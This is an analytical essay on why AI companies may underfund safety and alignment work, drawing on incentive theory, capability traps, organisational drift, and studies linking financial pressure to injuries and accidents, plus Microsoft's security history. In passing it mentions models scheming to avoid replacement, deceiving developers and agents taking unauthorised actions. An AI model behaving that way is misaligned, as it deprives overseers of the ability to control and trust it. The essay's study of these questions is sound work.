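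This line of work goes back to 2022, when the idea of a model scheming to avoid being replaced sounded like science fiction. By its share offering, Anthropic was telling investors that its safety research had commercial value, because corporate customers want agents that understand what they are asked to do and don't take dangerous steps on their own. So work that once seemed distant can become near-term, and research that a company supported for years without a return can become part of its product.

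That is a reason to keep funding such research, but it doesn't refute the claim about money. Ethical training for email assistants became valuable because companies started giving AI agents access to their email. Research on supervising systems far more capable than people has no customers yet, and if it ever gets them, the dangerous systems will already exist. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers both this research and work on monitors for near-term use, so it doesn't show how the chips are divided between them.

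## Why do organisations neglect work that prevents problems?

Factories, refineries and ferry companies neglected prevention long before AI companies did, and researchers have offered several explanations. Employers tend to reward what they can measure. Overworked people skip maintenance to meet immediate targets. Organisations learn faster from quick results than from slow ones, and many small savings can add up to a danger that nobody chose. The original works are decades old, so any prediction about OpenAI or Anthropic is an inference from them.

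### Pay and the task nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some much better than others. In one example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get less creative thinking.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has two tasks, raising a model's benchmark scores and looking for ways the model could cause harm. She spends t₁ hours a week on the scores and t₂ hours looking for harm. Her employer can't observe her effort and sees only a noisy signal of each:

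x₁ = t₁ + ε₁

x₂ = t₂ + ε₂

Each ε is a random error that averages zero, with variance σ₁² or σ₂². The higher the variance, the less the employer can learn from the signal. Her wage is a linear function of the two signals:

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

Here β is a fixed salary, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured performance. In practice the rewards could include promotions as well as bonuses.

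Her effort has a cost to her, C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on her total hours and rises more and more steeply. She also dislikes risky pay, to a degree r. If the two errors are independent, the job is worth this much to her:

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

An extra hour of work is equally hard for her whichever task she spends it on, so she will divide her time only if both tasks pay the same (α₁ = α₂). If the benchmark work pays even slightly more, she does best to spend all her time on it and none looking for harm.

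If nobody can measure the search for harm at all, σ₂² is infinite, and any reward based on x₂ would make her pay depend on chance. The employer therefore has to set α₂ to zero. To keep her doing both tasks, it must then set α₁ to zero too, even if it can measure the benchmark work perfectly.

She still works on a flat salary, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. Suppose she is happy to work 40 hours, and a total of T hours costs her ½(T − 40)². On a flat salary she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she splits them, so she agrees to spend 20 on each task. Now the employer adds a bonus of α₁ = 10 for each hour of benchmark work. She works until one more hour would cost her 10, which is at 50 hours, and spends them all on benchmarks. The employer gains 30 hours of benchmark work and loses all 20 hours of looking for harm.

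Whether that is a bad deal depends on what the lost hours were worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasurable task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Their example is a home builder whose punctuality is easy to check but whose attention to detail isn't. An AI company can sell a model that nobody has checked for harm, at least until something goes wrong, so its managers may think the 30 extra hours are worth more than the lost ones.

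The two tasks don't have to compete this directly. If only the first is measurable, and she does some of both, the best reward for it is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on benchmarks and on looking for harm is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much harder each task gets as the employee works more on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how much harder each task gets as she works more on that task itself. C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the time she takes away from looking for harm for each hour she adds to benchmarks. Suppose an hour of benchmark work is worth 10, an hour of looking for harm is worth 30, and each added hour of benchmark work takes half an hour from looking for harm. The top line of the formula is 10 − (30 × ½) = −5. The employer should then offer no benchmark bonus, and would even gain from penalising high scores if she couldn't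 lower them on purpose.

If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so a bonus for benchmark results also increases safety work. This may be true of research that makes a model both safer and more useful, but probably not of research on controlling systems that don't exist yet.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly cite evidence about sales. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where it was hard to measure what each person sold. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the model, but neither tests whether bonuses reduce preventive work.

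Staff at an AI company will probably drift away from safety work if promotions and computer chips go to the people behind successful launches. A similar shift is likely within safety teams. If managers can count blocked requests but can't judge theories about future models, researchers will gradually move from developing those theories to building filters that block requests. Equal pay would only partly help, because rival companies also make offers to people who worked on famous launches.

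Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that when an employer can divide tasks between two people, it should give the hardest-to-measure tasks to one and the easiest to the other, and offer strong incentives only to the second. This favours a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches over embedded staff whose managers answer for launch dates. The approach works less well for tasks that can't be split. An engineer who trains a model makes choices that affect safety all day, and she can always work faster by taking less care.

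An employer that can't reward a task can instead restrict the activities that compete with it. A company that forbids launches until testers have finished doesn't need to measure how valuable the tests are, because its engineers gain nothing by skipping them.

### The capability trap

Organisations can also neglect prevention without any bonus scheme. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied more than a dozen organisations over about a decade and repeatedly found a cycle they named the capability trap. "Capability" here means how well an organisation's equipment, people and routines work, not what an AI model can do.

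Output depends on how long people work and how much they get done per hour. Output per hour falls unless someone maintains the process, because machines age and procedures go out of date. When output falls short, a manager can ask people to improve the process, which takes months, or to work harder, which helps today. Once people have no spare hours left, they skip upkeep to make more time for production. Output rises at first because the equipment hasn't decayed yet. When it does, output falls short again, and people have even less time for upkeep.

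Suppose upkeep takes 20 percent of a team's working time, and without it the team's capacity falls by 2 percent a month. If the team drops upkeep, the share of its time spent on production rises from 80 to 100 percent, so output immediately rises by 25 percent. After *n* months, output is 1.25 × 0.98ⁿ times its old level.

| Months without upkeep | Capacity (start = 100) | Monthly output (old level = 100) |
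|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 125 |
| 6 | 89 | 111 |
| 11 | 80 | 100 |
| 12 | 78 | 98 |
| 24 | 62 | 77 |
| 36 | 48 | 60 |

Monthly output falls below its old level about 11 months after a manager cuts maintenance, but the team's total output since the cut stays higher than it would have been with maintenance for nearly two years. If the manager leaves after 18 months, the team will have produced about 6 percent more than if maintenance had continued, but the successor will take over a team whose monthly output is 13 percent below its old level.

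Getting out of the trap makes things worse at first. If the team resumes its old upkeep after 12 months, and this only stops further decay, output drops from 98 to 78 and stays there. To rebuild capacity, the team has to spend more time on upkeep than it did before. If spending 40 percent of its time on upkeep restored capacity by 2 percent a month, output would fall to 59, and capacity would take about a year to recover. A manager who is already missing targets will find that hard to propose.

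DuPont, the chemicals company, seems to have been in this trap in 1991. It spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. Repenning and Sterman explain how earlier cost cuts could have caused this. Mechanics have to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so the cuts fall on planned maintenance. Equipment then breaks down more often, which takes even more mechanics away from planned work.

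DuPont then taught its staff about the cycle with a role-playing game and moved mechanics back to planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that had not. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30 percent in its first six months, but the average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58. The DuPont comparison was not randomised, so better-managed plants may have joined the programme first. The Lima figures come largely from industry conference papers about the programme.

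*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two improvement efforts led by the same executive at the electronics division of a US car maker. The first cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one. The second was meant to speed up product development, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their job.

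Repenning and Sterman attribute much of the difference to delay. Manufacturing took less than a month from start to finish, so early gains appeared quickly and gave workers time for more improvements. Development projects took over three years, and meanwhile the engineers had to learn the new methods on top of their normal workload. Two cases at one company can't rule out other explanations, as the researchers acknowledge, but at least the same person was in charge of both.

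### Credit for the firefighters

Managers often fail to notice that pressure makes staff neglect preventive work, because the pressure appears to succeed. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of production per person each week and thinks the staff are slacking. Under pressure, people find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping upkeep and training. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking for all six, when the true figure was two. When the skipped upkeep reduces output months later, the manager decides that they are slacking again.

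This error is harder to correct when staff hide problems. At one company, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated how far they had got. Each hoped someone else would have to admit to a delay first.

Promotions then reinforce the cycle. Rescuing a failing project gets more notice than preventing a failure, because nobody sees the failure that didn't happen. A project leader told the researchers that the company's "culture rewards the heroes" and that this explained the leader's own career. Over the years, people who rescued projects fill the senior posts and tend to promote others like themselves.

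The 2002 paper adds some psychological reasons why people put repairs before prevention. Defective parts are easier to notice than the flaw that causes them, and repairing a part brings a quicker and more certain benefit than fixing the flaw. Managers also want to recover the money they spent on those parts, even though it is gone whether or not they make the repairs. Similarly, an AI company that has already paid to train a model might, when that model fails a safety test, find patching it more attractive than fixing the training method for the next one.

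Repenning and Sterman expect the trap to be more likely when improvements take longer to show results, when more other things change in the meantime, and when people and equipment have less slack. Frontier AI companies meet all three conditions. Alignment research can take years, models and rivals change within months, and chips are rarely idle. Safety tests and monitoring tools also go out of date when a new model behaves differently from the last one, so AI companies probably have to do more upkeep than a chemical plant does.

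We would therefore expect AI companies to put off this upkeep before launches and fund it in emergencies. OpenAI's 2026 breach roughly fits this pattern. Employees had reportedly warned about poor monitoring months earlier, and the company announced a stronger system afterwards.

The theory fits less well where the company doesn't suffer from its own neglect. Breakdowns at DuPont reduced its own output, which eventually gave it a reason to investigate. If an AI company drops its research on controlling future models, its current products may sell just as well. The damage could fall mostly on outsiders, and it might come all at once, without months of falling sales to warn the company.

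### Why quick returns crowd out slow ones

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation (refining what an organisation already does) from exploration (trying new things). Returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that did the work.

An organisation that learns from its own results will therefore tend to favour exploitation. It gets better at what it practises, so the familiar activity yields better results and the organisation has more reason to repeat it. Meanwhile, it gains little skill at the alternatives. March argues that each step can be sensible while the whole process is "potentially self-destructive".

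A company can judge results accurately and still make bad decisions. Suppose one project earns $1 million every quarter, and another has a 5 percent chance each quarter of earning $40 million, or $2 million on average. The second project has an 81 percent chance (0.95⁴) of earning nothing in its first year. A company that moves its money to whatever has paid best would usually cancel the better project, and would then never see the results that could change its mind.

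On this account, an AI company will keep improving its filters, because it quickly sees which ones work, but will lose interest in more speculative alignment research. Judging projects every quarter by what they have delivered is enough to cause this, even if the company isn't hostile to the research.

March also simulated an organisation of 50 people with a shared set of official beliefs about 30 facts. The people gradually adopted the official beliefs, which in turn changed to match those of the better-informed people. The beliefs ended up more accurate when people conformed slowly, because the official beliefs could improve only while some people still disagreed with them. When the facts kept changing and nobody left or joined, the beliefs eventually became no more accurate than chance. Moderate turnover prevented this, as long as some of the new people disagreed with the official beliefs.

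This is a toy model, but it suggests that safety specialists who join a product team may come to share its assumptions before they have changed any of them, regardless of how they are paid. It also suggests that some turnover in safety teams is healthy, if the company replaces the sceptics who leave with new ones.

March's basic argument fits AI companies poorly, because capability research is exploration too. It is expensive and uncertain, yet AI companies spend most of their research compute on it.

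March also argues that when organisations compete to be first, a good average may not be enough, because the winner needs an exceptionally good result. In a contest between two otherwise equal organisations, making one organisation's results more variable doesn't change its chance of winning. With several rivals it helps, and with a great many, an organisation's average result hardly matters. Weaker competitors then have a reason to gamble, which can push stronger ones to gamble too.

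Much safety work makes the worst outcomes less likely. In such a race, this lowers a company's chance of finishing last without raising its chance of finishing first. A bold new training method might do the opposite. So AI companies may be willing to explore, but mainly in directions that could put them ahead. This explains their spending better than a general preference for quick returns does.

### Drift towards the boundary

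Major accidents often follow years in which nobody made an obviously reckless decision. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained this by picturing an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and its work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

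Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. People also adapt when a colleague is missing or a delivery is late, and they keep the changes that save time or money. Together, these pressures and changes move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation unless something counteracts them.

Backup safeguards can hide the drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 dangerous situations, so that all three fail together once in a million. If cost-cutting makes each fail one time in ten, all three fail together once in a thousand. With 100 dangerous situations a year, accidents become a thousand times more frequent, going from one expected every 10,000 years to one every ten years. The people responsible for each safeguard see only that theirs has become ten times less reliable,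 and they may think the other two will make up for it.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the business had added equipment, accepted excess loads and passengers, put crews under time pressure and changed how the ship docked. Each was trying to run one part of the operation efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that in such cases an ordinary slip can set off the accident, and that preventing that slip would only have delayed it.

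At an AI company, one team might shorten a test by two days, another might narrow what it monitors, and a third might give a model slightly broader internet access. Each team could reasonably justify its change by citing the others' safeguards. An investigation after an accident would probably blame whoever made the last mistake.

Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies: safety campaigns, which work only as long as someone keeps them up, and extra safety margins, which people under pressure tend to use up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let staff practise working near it. Safety frameworks are meant to do something similar by stating which model capabilities require new safeguards. But nobody can calculate where the boundary lies for a new AI model, as engineers can calculate when a ferry will capsize. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models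 had crossed a threshold the company had set.

The evidence for drift comes mainly from accident investigations, which makes it weaker than the examples suggest. Investigators look back from a disaster and find a series of compromises. Companies that made similar compromises but had no accident are not investigated, so it is hard to say how much drift is normal. *Going Solid*, which applies Rasmussen's model to patient safety, also stresses that the model is descriptive and doesn't prescribe how an organisation should operate.

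Drift is also difficult to measure as it happens. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals in software systems are shares of a total, such as the share of effort spent on each activity. When one share rises, others have to fall, so a harmless trade-off can look like growing danger. The parts of the system also change before rare accidents can provide enough data. Similarly, if safety's share of an AI company's resources falls, the cause could be neglect or just a very large training run.

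### Some prevention is waste

The main objection to this account is that companies are sometimes right to cut preventive work. Tests that no longer detect anything and reviews that every project passes use up time and chips. If every cut counts as neglect, a company cannot correct the mistake of keeping them without being accused of neglect.

The same theories support this objection. March warned that organisations can explore too much and end up with many undeveloped ideas. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that workers who own the equipment they use may be too careful with it and produce too little. DuPont had more maintenance staff per dollar of plant value than its competitors and worse results, so a large maintenance budget doesn't guarantee much prevention. Safety teams also have an interest of their own, because they get more staff and influence when executives think the danger is great.

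A company should therefore cut some prevention work, but it is hard to tell which. Suppose a programme costs $10 million a year and would prevent an average of $40 million in damage a year if it works. It is worth keeping if it has more than a 25 percent chance of working. One sensible executive may put that chance at 15 percent and another at 40. If the damage would come from a rare disaster, a few years without one will barely change either estimate, as in the earlier example of a 2 percent annual risk.

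Managers are also likely to cut too much, because they see the saving at once while the loss may not appear for decades. That is a reason to distrust cuts made under pressure, but it doesn't show that any particular programme was worth keeping.

Waste is easier to find where small failures are common. The Lima refinery had more than 640 pump failures in 1991 and 131 in 1998, so its managers could see within a few years that better maintenance was working. AI companies can do something similar with misuse filters and agents that take unauthorised actions, since both produce many cases to count. For rarer dangers, they could plant a known flaw in a test model and see whether a safety team finds it. A team that kept missing such flaws would be a good candidate for cuts or new management.

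Neither method settles the value of research on systems much more capable than today's. Better filters don't necessarily make a company safer from a model that deceives its developers, and a flaw that people know how to plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Judgments about this research rest mostly on arguments, and people who disagree about those arguments can disagree about whether the same budget is neglectful or prudent.

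### Researchers who care about safety

The simplest version of the pay model is misleading because many safety researchers would do the work without a bonus. To account for this, suppose the engineer gets a personal satisfaction worth *v* from each hour she spends looking for harm. On flat pay she would now work 40 + *v* hours a week, all of them spent looking for harm. She would ignore a small benchmark bonus, but would switch to benchmark work once the bonus, α₁, was greater than *v*.

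A researcher's devotion to alignment research can bring her into conflict with her employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when workers enjoy private activities at the employer's expense, the employer may want to ban even a valuable one if staff would spend too much time on it. A manager who doubts the value of alignment research could see her work as such an activity.

Commitment matters less for compute than for time, since researchers choose how to spend their hours but usually not how many chips they get. OpenAI refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips even though the team cared a great deal about its research. Committed people may also be the first to leave when a company stops supporting their work, which would lower the average commitment of those who remain even if nobody changes their mind. Other committed researchers may do capability research for the sake of safety,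 because they believe a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones.

The managers at the car maker mostly didn't realise they were in a trap and blamed their engineers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, have publicly supported slowing down, so they almost certainly know about the problem. Teaching them about it with a game, as DuPont did with its plant staff, would probably change little. DuPont could also accept a temporary fall in output and expect to recover it through fewer breakdowns. But an AI company that slows down for safety may give its rivals a lead, and it can't count on safer models to win it back.

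## Does financial pressure measurably reduce prevention?

Financial pressure seems to reduce prevention, but usually by a modest amount and not everywhere. Several of the better studies find that injuries or accidents rise by roughly 5 to 15 percent when a company is short of money or struggling to meet a target. Others find no effect or an improvement.

Researchers can rarely measure prevention directly. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, note that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety. Researchers therefore mostly count the injuries and accidents that prevention should have stopped. This method works only where such events are fairly common.

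### What executives say they would cut

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives about what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Almost 80 percent agreed that their company would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55 percent said it would delay a new project even at a small cost to the company's value, but only 8 percent said it would change its accounting assumptions.

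Technology companies were more willing to cut than others (90 percent compared with 79 percent), though judging by the percentages, only about 40 of them answered. Private companies were at least as willing as listed ones, so the stock market can't be the only cause.

The executives' main reasons for meeting targets were the share price and their own reputations. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Only 40 percent agreed that meeting targets helped employees earn bonuses. This suggests that changing bonus schemes wouldn't remove the pressure, although executives may be reluctant to admit that they care about bonuses.

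The survey's main weakness is that its question was hypothetical. It also grouped three kinds of spending together, so an executive who would cut only advertising could still agree. The response rate was only about one in ten.

### Injuries at companies close to a target

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched US government injury data for 2002 to 2011 with the accounts of 868 companies. They compared companies that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, because a company that only just reaches a forecast is more likely to have strained to reach it.

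About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that narrowly met financial benchmarks, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The first rate is about 12 percent higher, or between 5 and 15 percent higher after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

Bad management is a poor explanation for this pattern, because it should produce the most injuries at companies that missed their forecasts. Among companies that just met theirs, injuries were higher where discretionary spending fell and where each employee produced more. This fits with managers cutting training and supervision, and employees working faster or longer.

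Caskey and Ozel report that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Managers have more reason to notice injuries in all three settings. For example, governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records.

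The study can't fully separate the effects of financial pressure from those of a busy quarter. A late rush of orders could exhaust workers and also lift profits just enough to meet the forecast, even if no manager decided to neglect safety.

Evidence also suggests that attention from analysts helps. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where unions and internal oversight were weak. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Analysts set the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but they can also ask difficult questions about accidents.

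### Debt, cash and new owners

Cohn and Wardlaw studied 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing.

Debt might still rise for a reason that also causes injuries. A fast-growing company, for example, may borrow heavily while it fills its workplaces with inexperienced or overworked staff. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

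- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies with foreign profits gained cash that others did not.
- Credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Oil prices swung widely during the 2000s. Oil companies had more cash when prices were high, including for their workplaces that had nothing to do with oil.

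In each case they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results were broadly consistent, with more cash leading to fewer injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by an estimated 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

The same pattern in three unrelated events is some of the best evidence that a shortage of money causes harm, since a hidden third factor would have to produce it each time. But the oil test covered only 19 affected companies, and the matching can't rule out every hidden difference. The ordinary year-to-year link between a workplace's injuries and its company's cash also disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself.

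An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found instead that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But the study used a small sample and counted violations rather than injuries, and a company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe when companies broke their loan terms and creditors gained more control, though lenders may still sometimes impose useful discipline.

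Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of listed US companies, even though private equity buyers usually borrow much of the price. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* put the fall at 11 to 15 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), reported no such fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. Leaving the stock market may therefore have improved safety at these companies more than the extra debt harmed it.

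Hospitals' safety records, by contrast, worsened after private equity firms bought them, according to research by Song and colleagues described in HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off*. The researchers suspected that staff shortages were the cause. Deaths were slightly lower than at comparable hospitals, perhaps because the patients were younger. The two buyout studies may differ because an employer pays for an injured worker through lost production and compensation, but may bear much less of the cost when a patient catches an infection.

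### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a closer match for AI companies than factories are, because their worst accidents are rare and kill customers. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She tested whether an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) predicted its accidents the following year. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and changes in technology over time.

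An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, which suggests that the link wasn't only due to some airlines having managers who were good at both profits and safety.

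The link between profits and accidents seemed strongest at the smaller airlines. At the largest ones, profits had no clear effect. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched large airlines more closely, or that these airlines found it easier to raise money.

The main weakness of Rose's study is the small number of accidents. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.17 were fatal, and the sample contained roughly 980 accidents over three decades. Even with that much data, the 95 percent confidence interval around her basic estimate includes zero, but only barely. Earlier studies with less data had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, and she thought they were too small to detect one.

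A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by BYU researcher Madsen, complicates the idea that richer airlines are safer. According to BYU's report on the study, airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7 percent lower.

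Madsen's result is closer to Caskey and Ozel's than to Rose's. It suggests that the most dangerous time is when a target is just within reach, because a small saving could then be enough to meet it. A company far below its target has less to gain from skipping an inspection.

### After a company sells shares

Companies that go public often do so after a breakthrough, so their research might become less impressive afterwards even if the listing had no effect. To account for this, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew, in a sample of nearly 2,000 companies from 1985 to 2003.

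Companies that withdraw may also be weaker, so Bernstein used movements in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index in the two months after each filing. Companies were more likely to withdraw when the index fell, and a brief fall shouldn't affect a company's research over the next five years except by changing whether it lists. He also confirmed that NASDAQ movements outside those two months did not predict later innovation.

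Going public reduced the novelty of companies' own research by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. The companies produced as many patents as before, but apparently on more conventional ideas. Inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave newly public companies, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent, according to Andrews (2013). Innovation fell more where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from investors.

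The companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies, and within five years almost a third of their patents came from these acquisitions. Bernstein cautioned in *IPOs and Innovation* (2012) that listings aren't necessarily bad for innovation overall, since the prospect of selling shares may encourage people to start ambitious companies. *Going Public* (2015) argues that listed companies innovate more but take fewer risks and produce fewer breakthroughs.

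The main weakness of this evidence for safety work is that patents don't measure prevention. A listed company might drop speculative research and still test its products carefully. Long-term alignment research resembles the kind of work that declined, but so does much capability research. The findings also apply best to companies whose listing depended on market conditions at the time, and may not apply to a company whose shares are in very high demand.

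### Do voters punish prevention?

Governments face pressure from elections rather than earnings targets. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied votes and federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings.

The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Relief of $68 per person in the three years before an election, the average for 2004, is estimated to add about 1.5 percentage points to the party's vote compared with no relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

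Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Allowing for statistical error alone, the figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The next dollar would probably prevent less than the average one if governments had funded the most urgent projects first.

The title of their paper blames short-sighted voters, but election results can't show what voters want. Voters may like prevention but not know that the government paid for it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports two national surveys of Americans. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief.

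Voters probably value prevention, and politicians get little credit for it because few people see it happen. People can easily support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* likewise found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief.

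### Microsoft's computer security, 2002 to 2024

Microsoft has strengthened, reorganised and then rebuilt its security work over more than two decades. In 2001 the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through flaws in its software and caused damage around the world. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, its chairman, sent staff a memo about "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when adding features conflicted with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security".

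Microsoft then halted development of Windows for about two months, trained some 8,500 people in security and had them search existing code for flaws. The halt was a sacrifice, because thousands of engineers stopped building features the company could sell. But Microsoft also had a commercial reason for it, since the worms had hurt its customers and its software was widely known to be at fault. In 2004 it made a set of security checks, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products.

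In September 2014, during a round of 18,000 layoffs, Microsoft broke up Trustworthy Computing as a separate group. Some of its staff lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to the cloud and enterprise division or to the legal department. The compulsory checks continued. The new arrangement was closer to embedding staff in other teams, which could have strengthened or weakened security work.

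In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged login credentials with a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the breach was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that the company had drifted away from the principles in Gates's memo.

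According to one of the board's findings, Microsoft suspended a preventive measure to avoid outages, which was also a sensible goal. The company used to replace signing keys of this kind by hand. After the procedure caused a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them until it could automate the process. It still had not automated the process by 2023, so a key that it should have retired years earlier still worked. An old key does no visible harm until someone steals it, so the risk is easier to overlook than an outage that annoys customers immediately.

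Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, almost the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier. Microsoft also tied part of its top executives' pay to security. By September 2024 it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. That is a very large effort, but the figure is Microsoft's own and does not measure how much the work reduced risk.

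The order of events doesn't prove that breaking up the group in 2014 led to the breach in 2023. In the nine years between them, Microsoft moved much of its business from software on customers' computers to services on its own, and its attackers became more capable. The group was known mainly for making code safer, while the breach involved the handling of keys. Nobody knows whether a separate team would have insisted on replacing the keys.

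The history doesn't establish commercial pressure as the cause either. The board found that other cloud companies, which were competing for the same customers, had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Pressure may have contributed, but it can't by itself explain why Microsoft did worse than its rivals. The sequence does suggest that a large commitment can fade without anyone cancelling it, and that Microsoft made its biggest efforts after public failures.

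### How far the findings apply to AI companies

AI companies' most common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, are fairly similar to workplace injuries. They happen often, each one does limited damage, and skipping checks would probably make them more frequent. Financial pressure probably reduces prevention at AI companies, as it does at factories and airlines, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

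The type of pressure matters too. Anthropic is short of compute but has plenty of cash, so research on companies that can't afford safety equipment is little direct evidence about it. Nobody has tested whether a shortage of chips has the same effect as a shortage of money. The research on earnings targets is more relevant now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public and analysts can publish forecasts for it. Bernstein's finding about better-protected chief executives suggests that the founders' control over the general vote may protect Anthropic somewhat.

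Rapid growth makes the evidence harder to apply to AI companies. Probably few of the companies that Cohn and Wardlaw studied grew as fast as Anthropic. New staff, overloaded teams and unfamiliar models could all weaken safety even if investors applied no pressure. If an AI company's safety record gets worse after it goes public, growth will be an obvious alternative explanation to investor pressure.

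The effects in these studies could matter more for a catastrophe that happens only when several safeguards fail. If a company faces a 2 percent annual risk of a disaster and pressure raises that by 12 percent, the risk becomes 2.24 percent. But if the company relies on three independent safeguards, like the plant in the earlier example, and pressure makes each 12 percent more likely to fail, the risk rises by 40 percent (1.12³), to 2.8 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how pressure affects the safeguards at an AI company.

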